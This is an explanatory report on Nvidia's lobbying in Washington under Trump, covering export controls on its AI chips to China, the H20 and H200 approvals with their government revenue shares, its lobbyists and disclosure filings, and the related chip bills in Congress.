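# Nvidia in Washington under Trump: its lobbying, Jensen Huang's access to the president, and the fight over chip sales to China

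## Why does Nvidia's business depend on decisions in Washington?

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designs most of the chips that run advanced AI. Since 2022, the US government has limited which of those chips Nvidia can sell to China. Nvidia did little in public about the limits until Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, began arguing against them to Trump directly. Trump let Nvidia sell one restricted chip, the H20, to China in 2025 and approved a more powerful one, the H200, that December. Huang resigned in November 2026, returned 11 days later at Trump's urging, and in December answered questions in Congress about Nvidia chips that had reached China against the rules.

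The chips in question are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia invented in 1999 for video games. GPUs perform a huge number of calculations at once, as training or running an AI model requires. In 2012 University of Toronto researchers used Nvidia chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what is in a photograph, and the company then shifted its investment towards AI, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). By January 2025 Nvidia had more than 80% of the GPU market, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips*.

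Nvidia also supplies the software that programmers use to work with its chips, most importantly CUDA. In its *Form 10-K* (2025), the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, the company counted more than 4,400 applications that run on its products. Developers who have built on CUDA have a reason to keep buying Nvidia chips, and much of the argument about China depends on that incentive.

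China accounted for 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, the last year before the restrictions of 2025, according to *U.S. Lifts Ban on AI Chips for China*. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) gives $19.7 billion for China and Hong Kong in the year to January 2026, or about 9%. The two shares are hard to compare because during that year Nvidia switched from counting sales by shipping destination to counting them by the location of the direct customer's headquarters. In February 2026 Nvidia forecast $78 billion of revenue for the following quarter, assuming no sales of data centre computing chips to China. So the company can do very well without China, but it could grow by selling there. Huang has put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion.

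### How the government stops a sale

Export controls are US rules that ban the sale of certain goods abroad, or require government permission for it, for reasons of national security or foreign policy. Congress authorized them in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and left nearly all the details to the executive branch. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. For AI chips, it sets thresholds for total processing power and for processing power relative to the chip's size. Chips above these thresholds need an export licence, which is government permission to sell a controlled product to a particular buyer or country, often with conditions.

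The government has not formally banned these chips, but Nvidia's sales depend on how officials treat licence applications. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed requests to sell chips like the H200 to China with a "presumption of denial", meaning that it refused them unless the applicant could overcome that presumption. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to a case-by-case review for chips that met certain conditions. Congress did not vote on the change. Nvidia's 10-K of early 2025 shows how much the presumption mattered: after more than two years of licence requirements, the company had not received one licence to ship its restricted products to China, and understood that its customers had not either.

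BIS can also act faster by sending a company a private letter that "informs" it of an unacceptable risk in some kind of sale. The company then needs a licence for such sales. These "is informed" letters require no new law or published rule, and Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, a law firm's note to clients, describes their growing use.

The government gave Nvidia such a notice on 9 April 2025, when it began requiring a licence to export the H20 chip to China. Nvidia disclosed the government's stated reason in a securities filing the following week, which was that buyers might use the H20 in a Chinese supercomputer or divert it to one, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter. Nvidia (2025) reported that it could not ship another $2.5 billion's worth and took a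 $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed.

### Weaker chips for China

Nvidia designed the H20 because of earlier export limits. In August 2022 the Biden administration required licences for exports to China of the A100 and H100, then Nvidia's best AI chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower connections between chips, which kept them under the limit. In October 2023 the government changed the thresholds to cover the A800 and H800 too, and on 23 October it told Nvidia that the new rules applied to those chips immediately, without the grace period in the published rule.

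Nvidia's next attempt was the H20, launched in 2024. It has far less processing power than the H100, but it has more memory and moves data in and out of that memory faster. Memory matters a great deal for running a finished model, as opposed to training a new one. Because the rules limited processing power, a chip could comply with them and still be very useful, as critics of the H20 have pointed out ever since.

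The Biden administration's last rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, reached well beyond China. BIS published it in January 2025, a few days before Trump took office. It would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, were exempt from the restrictions. China and Russia remained barred. Every other country, including Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel, faced a cap on chip imports, which it could raise by agreement with Washington. The rule was meant to keep China from obtaining chips through third countries. It would also have let the government limit Nvidia's sales to much of the world, including the Gulf states that were then planning enormous data centres.

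The rule never took effect. On 13 May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, although Willkie's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) notes that the text stayed in the regulations for the time being. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, described the resulting gap in the export controls in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026). The Biden administration had folded older limits on Chinese-owned companies outside China into the new rule, so without enforcement, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore could apparently buy servers full of Blackwell chips, a generation that Trump had said China should not have.

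BIS stated on 31 May 2026 that such sales do need a licence. Quartz (2026) reports that a supply-chain source told Reuters hundreds of thousands of chips had gone through the gap by then. An Nvidia official said the statement changed nothing for the company, because the Commerce Department had already imposed the requirement on it by letter. Both accounts can be true, because a letter binds the company that receives it but would not by itself have stopped a server maker from reselling Nvidia chips it had bought.

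### The argument over selling to China

Nvidia argues that if Chinese developers can buy its chips, they will keep writing software for its CUDA platform, and the United States will keep some hold over them. If they cannot, they would buy from Huawei, the Chinese technology company that makes the rival Ascend chips. Huawei would then have the money and the users to improve its products and sell them abroad. Huang told investors in 2025 that "shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad", according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He does not ask for unlimited sales. The *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, says that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country.

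Members of the Trump administration have made the same case more bluntly. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the aim was to have Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Gordon 2025, *U.S.-China chip war*).

The evidence for this is fairly thin. In August 2025 Gordon found that Huawei's chips compared well with those Nvidia could then sell in China, but not with Nvidia's best. In May 2026 Huang said that Huawei had just had a record year, was exporting its technology and was "flourishing in our absence", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*. But Huang has an obvious interest in saying so, and the bans may not have caused Huawei's good year. Beijing also influences whether Chinese companies come to depend on Nvidia. In August 2025, when Washington was willing to allow H20 sales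 again, Chinese officials warned companies against using Nvidia's chips for government-related work.

Supporters of controls base their case on China's shortage of computing power. Feith told the senators that China has engineers, energy and money, so chips are the one place where the United States can hold it back. He cited estimates from research groups. One estimate is that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. The Institute for Progress estimates that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. These figures are partly projections from company roadmaps, and Feith was arguing for tighter rules. But leaders at the Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have also said in public that limited access to advanced chips holds them back.

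Huang has said that China already has all the chips it needs, and more than enough for national security. But China's commercial AI labs complain of shortages, and their complaints are better evidence of their supply than the word of a company that wants to sell to them. Huang may be right about the military, which could have enough chips for its purposes while AI companies run short.

Few people dispute that chips sold to China help its AI laboratories. *U.S. Lifts Ban on AI Chips for China* cites a TechCrunch report that DeepSeek trained R1, the model that made the company well known in early 2025, partly on H20 chips. The link to China's military is harder to establish. Feith pointed to a Reuters report that two Chinese universities close to the People's Liberation Army had bought servers from Super Micro, a large Nvidia customer. The purchases are a fair reason for suspicion, but they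 do not show how the universities used the servers. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher whom Gordon interviewed, expected private companies to buy the vast majority of Nvidia's chips in China.

Both parties in Congress still take the risk seriously. At Huang's hearing on 3 December 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, said she had not met one American of either party who would let China's military use American AI technology, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

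Both supporters and critics of the export controls can cite smuggling as evidence. Feith cited an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a middle value of about 660,000, or a third of all China's computing power. Feith takes this as proof that the controls are restricting China's supply, since nobody smuggles what they can easily buy or make. It could equally show that the controls are badly failing to keep chips out. Huang used to say confidently that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) found none of that confidence in his answers to House members on 1 December 2026, and two days later he told the Senate that no company could stop smuggling alone.

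Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different periods. The estimates of China's shortage cover the present and the next year or two, and supporters of controls have much better evidence for that period. Nvidia is forecasting what Chinese industry will become if it goes a decade without American chips. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable US controls to spur it on, so it would pursue its own chips anyway. That weakens Nvidia's forecast but doesn't settle what will happen in chips.

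### What lobbying reports reveal

The public can follow some of Nvidia's efforts to win this argument, because the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies that employ lobbyists to report to Congress every quarter. Each report gives the company's total spending on federal lobbying for the quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000. It also lists the subjects and bills the company lobbied on, the chambers of Congress and agencies its lobbyists contacted, and the lobbyists' names. Outside firms file their own reports on the fees they receive. The company's total should already include those fees, so adding the two together counts the same money twice.

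A company reports its lobbying spending as a single total, so one that lobbied on export controls, taxes and immigration in the same quarter does not have to show how much it spent on each. It also does not have to name the officials its lobbyists met or disclose what anyone asked for or promised.

A chief executive's own meetings with officials mostly don't appear in lobbying filings. Asking the president or a cabinet secretary for an export licence can count as a lobbying contact under the Act. But the Act treats an employee as a lobbyist only if that person makes more than one such contact and spends at least 20% of their working time on lobbying over three months. The head of a company with some 36,000 employees could meet the president several times in a quarter and stay far below 20%. The company would then not have to name its chief executive in the filing, or list the White House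 unless one of its lobbyists had also contacted it. The cost of the executive's time belongs in the company's spending total, but readers can't separate it from the rest. If Nvidia's filings omit Huang's meetings with Trump, that alone doesn't suggest the company broke the law.

Nvidia did little lobbying in Washington before 2024. It spent $90,000 in 2022, when the government cut off China's access to Nvidia's two best AI chips, and $500,000 in 2023, according to figures from the research group OpenSecrets that Goldman cites. It often left policy arguments to trade associations. Nvidia's *Public Policy Engagement* (2025) lists the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet among its memberships, but states that belonging to a group does not mean agreeing with its positions.

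Huang did not endorse a candidate in the 2024 election. When an interviewer asked him that December about the Biden administration's latest controls on chipmaking equipment, he said that "interactions with the administration have been great", and the audience laughed. Nvidia was less polite a month later, when the administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. In a blog post published a week before Trump took office, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, called the rule "sweeping overreach" and credited the first Trump administration with laying the foundation for America's success in AI.

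## How much has Nvidia spent on lobbying, whom has it hired, and what has it asked for?

Nvidia's reported lobbying spending rose steeply in the same months that Finkle attacked the AI Diffusion Rule. The company spent close to $1 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months* (2025). A year earlier, it had paid two outside firms $80,000 each. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, puts the total for 2025 at $4.9 million, up from $640,000 in 2024.

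### Spending by quarter

Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, published lobbying figures for the first nine months of 2025, and Nvidia (2026) filed a report for the first quarter of 2026. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) covers the second quarter. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) gives a combined total for Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic for the third quarter.

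| Quarter | Nvidia's reported spending | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | $160,000 | Wccftech |
| Q2 to Q4 2024 | $480,000 in all | Remainder of the year's $640,000 |
| Q1 2025 | Close to $1 million | Wccftech |
| Q2 2025 | About $600,000 | Remainder of the first nine months' $3.46 million |
| Q3 2025 | $1.9 million | Legis1 |
| Q4 2025 | $1.44 to $1.51 million | Remainder of the year's total |
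| Q1 2026 | $1.29 million | Nvidia |
| Q2 2026 | $1.25 million | Issue One |
| Q3 2026 | Part of about $7.5 million, with OpenAI and Anthropic | Project On Government Oversight |

Nvidia's spending peaked in the summer of 2025, and by the spring of 2026 it had fallen by about a third.

Figures for Nvidia's lobbying spending in the last quarter of 2025 range from $1.44 million to $1.51 million, mostly because of rounding. If the year's total was $4.9 million, subtracting the first nine months leaves $1.44 million. A figure of $1.46 million also circulates, and it would make the year's total $4.92 million, which also rounds to $4.9 million. *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard 2026) gives $4.97 million for the year, which leaves $1.51 million for the quarter. Nvidia may have amended one of its earlier reports.

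Nvidia's lobbying certainly grew between 2024 and 2025, but the jump in reported spending from $640,000 to almost $5 million probably overstates by how much. The 2024 total is exactly four quarters at $160,000, so it probably consists only of fees to outside firms. According to the Senate's database, Nvidia registered to lobby on its own behalf on 31 March 2025, and from then on it had to report the cost of its own lobbyists too. Finkle was already running government affairs before that date, and the 2024 total probably leaves out his salary.

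Project On Government Oversight may have counted the outside firms' fees twice, which would overstate the spending further. It found that the three companies' combined spending rose 22% to $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, which implies about $6.1 million in the second. But the companies' own reports for the second quarter add up to only $4.42 million. Fees that outside firms reported separately could explain the difference. If so, nobody can work out Nvidia's share of the $7.5 million or compare that total with the earlier quarters.

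Nvidia still spends modestly on lobbying for a large technology company. Its 2025 total equaled about twelve minutes of its revenue. Meta spent $26.29 million that year and Microsoft $9.36 million, while OpenAI spent nearly $3 million.

In the second quarter of 2026, Meta spent nearly $6 million on lobbying, Anthropic $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Issue One puts Microsoft's spending at about $3 million, while The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) puts it at $2.69 million, perhaps because the two count subsidiaries differently. The Next Web's headline is true of the two AI companies combined, but OpenAI alone spent $50,000 less than Nvidia. Anthropic alone has outspent Nvidia since at least the first quarter. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's spending rose 26% from that quarter to the second, so it must have spent about $1.56 million in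 the first, compared with Nvidia's $1.29 million.

### The in-house team

Nvidia named five in-house lobbyists in its report for early 2026. All but Finkle had worked in government, two mainly for Republicans and two mainly for Democrats.

Stewart Barber and Zachary Isakowitz both served in the first Trump administration, Barber at the Office of the US Trade Representative and then in the White House until January 2021, and Isakowitz at the Treasury. Isakowitz later became legislative director for Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who in 2023 became chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export controls.

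On the Democratic side, David Shahoulian was a chief counsel on the House Judiciary Committee, working with Representative Zoe Lofgren, and held posts at the Department of Homeland Security under Obama and Biden. Flynn Rico-Johnson worked for Senator Amy Klobuchar, then Representative Doris Matsui, and then a member of the Federal Communications Commission.

Nvidia recruited lobbyists from its own industry. Barber and Shahoulian had lobbied for Intel, and Isakowitz for the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' main trade group in Washington. Legis1 took the hiring of Rico-Johnson as a sign that Nvidia expected trouble over competition policy, because Klobuchar is a leading voice on technology antitrust. But Nvidia's filing shows that Rico-Johnson left Klobuchar's office in 2018 and was at the communications commission until June 2025.

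Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, oversees the government affairs team from the company's headquarters in California, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang's 'pitbull' lawyer ran $10 million lobbying campaign* (2026). In June 2026 Nvidia hired Bruce Andrews as chief external affairs officer to head government affairs in Washington and report to Teter, according to Cherney's *Nvidia hires veteran lobbyist Bruce Andrews to head government affairs* for Reuters. Andrews had run government affairs at Intel, and before that he was an official in Obama's Commerce Department.

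Teter also seems to do much of the persuading personally. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) cites three unnamed sources who said Teter spoke several times a day with senior officials, including Lutnick, the commerce secretary. CBS describes Teter as central to the campaign, yet Nvidia's public lobbying report for early 2026 did not list the executive as a lobbyist. That could be lawful if lobbying took up less than a fifth of Teter's working time. Not every call counts towards that share, since the Act exempts, for example, answers to an official's request for information.

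### The outside firms

Nvidia hired two firms in August 2025. The Vogel Group began work on the 5th and BGR Government Affairs on the 14th. Trump had agreed in July to let H20 sales to China resume, so neither firm's work can explain that decision. Both were working for Nvidia well before the approval of the H200 in December.

The Vogel Group's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) names six lobbyists. Alex Vogel, the firm's head, was chief counsel to Bill Frist when Frist led the Senate Republicans. Kathryn Hendrickson had worked in the White House and as deputy chief of staff at the US Trade Representative's office, and Stephen Borg was chief of staff to Republican congressman Timothy Johnson. The Vogel Group (2025) reported $40,000 in income from Nvidia for July to September 2025. Its description of the work gives almost no useful detail. It mentions chip design and AI and adds that no specific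 legislation was pending in the first quarter of 2025, although the report covered the third. Nvidia uses almost the same sentence in its own filings, so the firm may have copied it.

BGR Government Affairs (2026) earned more, reporting $120,000 for the last quarter of 2025, about 8% of Nvidia's total for those months. Two of its five lobbyists on the account, Dan Greenwood and Joseph Lai, had handled relations with Congress for the White House, although the filing does not give dates or name the president. Lai and a third lobbyist, Erskine Wells, had also worked for Senator Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican. Wicker chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, which writes the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress was fighting over chip exports in that bill at the time.

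Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, which Nvidia had also hired by that autumn, has the most evenly bipartisan team. Legis1 counted ten lobbyists in the firm's registration. They include Nadeam Elshami, a former chief of staff to the Democratic leader in the House, and Alice Lugo, a former chief counsel to the Democratic senator Bob Menendez. John Reising used to work in the office of the House Republican majority leader, and Legis1 presumes that the Edward Randall Royce listed is the former Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Nvidia also used Tiber Creek Group in 2025.

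Nvidia has many documented ties to Republicans in Congress, particularly through BGR and Vogel. Its clearest ties to Trump's first administration are through its own employees Barber and Isakowitz, who list posts dated to that period. Among the lobbying firms, Brownstein gives Nvidia its best connection to Democratic leaders.

These connections began to matter more after the November 2026 midterms, since Democrats take over key committees in January 2027. Scott (2026), in *Nvidia (NASDAQ*, describes BGR and Brownstein as firms with deep Democratic ties that Nvidia hired in response to the crisis around Huang's resignation. But the filings show that Nvidia hired both more than a year earlier, and BGR's team on the account has mainly Republican credentials. The more telling hire in Scott's account is Joshua Levy, a lawyer who specialises in congressional investigations.

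*Brian Mast* (Turner 2026), a summary of the CBS report, puts the number of Nvidia's lobbyists at 34, up from four in 2022. Nvidia had only five in-house lobbyists in early 2026, so the 34 must include people at outside firms.

In these reports, Nvidia also seems to use outside firms to lobby Congress and its own staff to lobby the executive branch. BGR and Vogel reported contacts with the House and Senate only. Nvidia's employees reported lobbying the Commerce and Treasury departments and three bodies that serve the president: the National Security Council, the National Economic Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

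Nvidia formed a federal political action committee in August 2026, according to *Nvidia forms PAC to expand Washington lobbying* (Lee, 2026). Such a committee collects voluntary donations, typically from a company's employees, and gives them to candidates' campaigns. It reports to the Federal Election Commission, so its donations do not appear in the lobbying totals.

### The Semiconductor Industry Association and the $10.5 million

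CBS News reported on 1 December 2026 that Teter had "helped run" a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. It also reported that Teter, a longtime board member of the Semiconductor Industry Association, had helped to direct the association's lobbying. The association itself disclosed spending far less than $10.5 million in its filings.

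Turner reports that the association spent $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025, the most in its history, including $250,000 on outside firms. Adding Nvidia's $4.97 million brings the total to about $6.8 million. Pritchard could not find the remaining $3.7 million in the filings. CBS may have counted a longer period. Including the $2.54 million Nvidia reported for the first half of 2026 would leave $1.2 million unexplained, which is close to what the company has been spending each quarter. This is only a guess at how CBS counted, but if it is right, most of the money was Nvidia's own.

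Nvidia and the association each report a single total that covers China and other subjects, so even a correct sum would not show how much they spent lobbying on China. Adding the totals may also count some money twice, because Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying, which includes the share of trade association dues that pays for lobbying.

The claim that Teter took over the association comes from people CBS does not name. One former association official said Teter had co-opted the group to lobby against stricter controls. Another former industry group official said Teter came to dominate it as an "aggressive attack dog". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, speaking on the record, called the association "a very vocal advocate on loosening controls". His comment supports the account of what the association wanted, but it is weaker evidence that Teter was the reason,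 because other members, such as AMD, also sell chips to China and had their own grounds for opposing the controls.

### The chip bills

Nvidia lobbied under five subject headings in early 2026: trade, energy, labour and competition, the computer industry, and defence. It named bills only under trade, and all of them concerned exports or the National Defense Authorization Act. Two years earlier, its outside firms had lobbied on trade, subsidies for American chip factories, and wireless technology.

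Nvidia writes only that it lobbied on "issues related to" a bill, so readers have to infer its position from its actions and its statements elsewhere.

Nvidia listed the Chip Security Act in its reports for the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, when it was still a bill. It would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location, and exporters to tell the government if they learned that chips had been diverted. Nvidia also listed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to computing power that Chinese companies can rent over the internet without importing any chips.

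Nvidia fought hardest in 2025 over the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American companies before selling them to China. Supporters wanted to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026. They presented it as a remedy for shortages at home, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025) quotes their description of it as "a measured, technical, and time-sensitive solution". If American companies were waiting for chips, Nvidia would have lost Chinese customers but not sales overall. It might still have objected to having to prove, before each sale to China, that no American buyer was waiting.

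Nvidia's public campaign focused on who was behind the proposed rules. *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China* describes a lobbying blitz in which the company blamed the rules on "A.I. doomers", its name for people who fear that AI will end in catastrophe. The company also portrayed the rules as left-wing paranoia, although Republicans had proposed them.

On 3 December 2025, as Congress was finishing the NDAA, Huang met Trump and then, separately, Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025). Lawmakers left the GAIN AI Act out of the NDAA, as 3DTested's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control* reported. Nvidia had openly opposed the act for months, and its omission is the closest the company has come to a legislative victory. The meetings are weak evidence of Nvidia's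 influence, however, because they came at the very end of a long negotiation. 3DTested points out that the victory was worth less than it seemed, because China was itself restricting imports of Nvidia's chips.

The bill's supporters soon planned another, the Secure and Feasible Exports Act, which would write the existing limits on sales to China into law so that a president could not loosen them alone. Nvidia did not name that bill in its lobbying report for early 2026, but it did name the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can review large arms sales. This would be a much bigger change for Nvidia than having to serve American customers first, because a Commerce Department licence would no longer be enough and Congress could block a sale the president supported.

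Lawmakers added the AI OVERWATCH Act to the NDAA for 2027 in July 2026, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). By September, Nvidia and its rival AMD were lobbying the Trump administration to have the chip provisions removed or softened, and Warren was warning that corporate profit might override national security. Congress had still not settled the matter when Huang testified to the Senate on 3 December 2026. That week, the Washington Sun published a report titled *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*.

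## How did Nvidia win permission to sell the H20 and H200 to China, and on what terms?

Many lawmakers want a say over chip exports because Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 to China without asking Congress. Huang met Trump a few days before each approval. But Huang had also seen Trump shortly before the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, so meeting him did not guarantee a favorable decision.

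### The dinner and the H20 restriction

In early April 2025 Huang attended a $1 million-a-seat dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. The White House then dropped its plan to restrict the H20, according to WBHM's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*. Goldman (2025), in *Trump’s Nvidia deal lays bare the contradictions in America’s AI policy*, wrote more cautiously that the White House had "supposedly" paused the plan, reportedly after Huang promised new investment in the United States.

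Any pause was very short. The government notified Nvidia of the licence requirement on 9 April and told the company on 14 April that it would last indefinitely. That day, Nvidia announced that it would produce up to $500 billion worth of AI infrastructure in the United States over four years, but the pledge did not prevent the restriction. The figure is the value of the equipment that Nvidia and its manufacturing partners hoped to make, not the cost of building factories, though Goldman describes it as investment.

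The administration was also divided. On the day of the pledge, Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, called for "strict and simple export controls" and said the United States should stop helping China catch up.

Nvidia first estimated that the restriction would cost it about $5.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025). It later recorded a smaller charge of $4.5 billion because it could reuse some of the materials.

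### The July reversal

Huang spent the next three months trying to change Trump's mind. According to OODA Loop's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*, which quotes The New York Times, he travelled with the president, testified before Congress and courted White House officials sympathetic to global business. He repeated his usual warning about Chinese competitors and argued that the H20 was much weaker than Nvidia's best chips.

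Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July 2025. Nvidia did not yet have a licence, but four days later it announced that the government had "assured Nvidia that licenses will be granted", as Fortune (2025) reported. Huang, who was in Beijing that week, gave the news on Chinese state television.

Administration officials gave more than one reason for the reversal. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that selling the H20 would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but he also linked the sales to a trade deal under which China would resume exporting rare-earth magnets. Bloomberg's *Trump's U-Turn on Nvidia Spurs Talk of Grand Bargain With China* (2025) reports that the Commerce Department gave AMD similar assurances.

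Huang's meeting with Trump probably helped, since Trump heard his case directly and the decision came soon after. But the trade talks could have led to the same decision that week, and no published account of the meeting shows how much each contributed.

The licences took several more weeks. Huang saw Trump again on 6 August, and the Financial Times reported that BIS began issuing licences two days later. By then the government had made payment a condition of the licences.

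### The 15% revenue share

Trump told reporters on 11 August 2025 that he had asked Huang for 20% of the revenue from H20 sales to China in return for approving them, that Huang had asked for 15%, and that they had settled on 15%. He said the money was for the country and described the H20 as an obsolete chip. The arrangement covered only Nvidia's H20 sales to China and AMD's sales there of a comparable chip, the MI308.

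The government's share applied to revenue, so Nvidia would owe it regardless of what the chips cost to make. On $1 billion of sales, the government would receive $150 million at 15%, or $250 million at the 25% that Trump later set for the H200. If the chips earned Nvidia's usual gross margin of about 75%, those payments would equal a fifth and a third of the gross profit, and a larger fraction if the margin were lower.

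The government probably never collected the 15%. Nvidia told investors in late August 2025 that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15% or more, but had not published a regulation requiring it. By late October Nvidia had made only about $50 million from H20s sold under the licences, according to Game Industry Library's (2025) summary of the company's quarterly report. Fifteen percent of that would have been $7.5 million, and there is no good public evidence that Nvidia paid it.

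### Was the 15% legal?

One of the two main legal objections to the payment of 15% of revenue is that the US Constitution forbids any tax or duty on goods exported from a state. The Supreme Court allows the government to charge exporters for services if the charge roughly matches what the services are worth. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo. A payment based on revenue has the same problem.

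The other objection is based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the licensing system. It prohibits fees "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. A payment the president demands in return for approving a licence looks very much like such a fee.

The administration could have replied that the payment was not a tax because the companies had agreed to it. It could also have argued that a chip made in Taiwan and shipped directly to China is not exported from any American state. Neither is a good answer to the ban on licence fees. But the practical obstacle to a lawsuit was that Nvidia and AMD, which had the clearest right to sue, wanted the licences and had no reason to endanger them.

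Six Democratic senators, including Chuck Schumer, Mark Warner and Elizabeth Warren, wrote to Trump on 15 August asking him to reverse the decision. They said he was trading away a security advantage for what amounted to a sales commission. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, had already warned against giving the government a financial reason to approve sensitive exports. His objection would hold even if the payment were legal, because officials who are supposed to judge a sale on security grounds would also be judging a source of government income.

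The administration offered little legal defence of the arrangement. Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, said on 12 August that the Commerce Department was still working out its legality and mechanics. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, suggested the next day that the government might extend the model to other industries.

### The H200 approval

Huang met Trump again on 3 December 2025. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators* (Brown, 2025) describes the meeting as part of a wider effort by technology executives to secure favourable federal policies. Huang told reporters afterwards that he and Trump had discussed export controls, but would not give details. He also said he did not know whether China would accept the H200 if Washington allowed the sale, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept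 H200 Chips* (2025).

Trump announced the approval on social media five days later, on 8 December. Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China in exchange for a 25% cut, and other American chipmakers could have similar terms (Albergotti, 2025, *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*). Trump excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. He said that he had told Xi Jinping, China's president, and that Xi had responded favourably.

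The meeting came late in the decision. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) describes weeks of deliberation between Trump and his advisers before the announcement. According to the single unnamed source for Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), officials considered options from selling China no AI chips to selling it all of them to overwhelm Huawei. The source said Trump chose the H200 because Huawei already sold AI systems with comparable performance, which made the security risk seem lower.

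The comparison with Huawei is weaker than it sounds because Huawei can make up for less powerful chips by connecting more of them in each system. If China's main problem is that it cannot make enough advanced chips, as supporters of export controls argue, then a comparable Huawei system doesn't make additional H200s harmless, because they would still add to China's total computing power.

### The conditions and the 25% tariff

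The January 2026 rule that opened H200 applications to case-by-case review also set conditions. Nvidia has to show that there is enough supply for American customers, according to NewsNation's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* (2026). It also has to show that making chips for China will not take manufacturing capacity away from those customers. Its shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half the volume it ships to American customers. Chinese buyers must screen their own customers and may not use the chips for military purposes. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before they go to China.

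The testing requirement gave the government a new way to collect its money. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing before they can go on to China. That same month, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports on national security grounds. He exempted chips imported for American data centres, but the tariff applies to H200s on their way to China.

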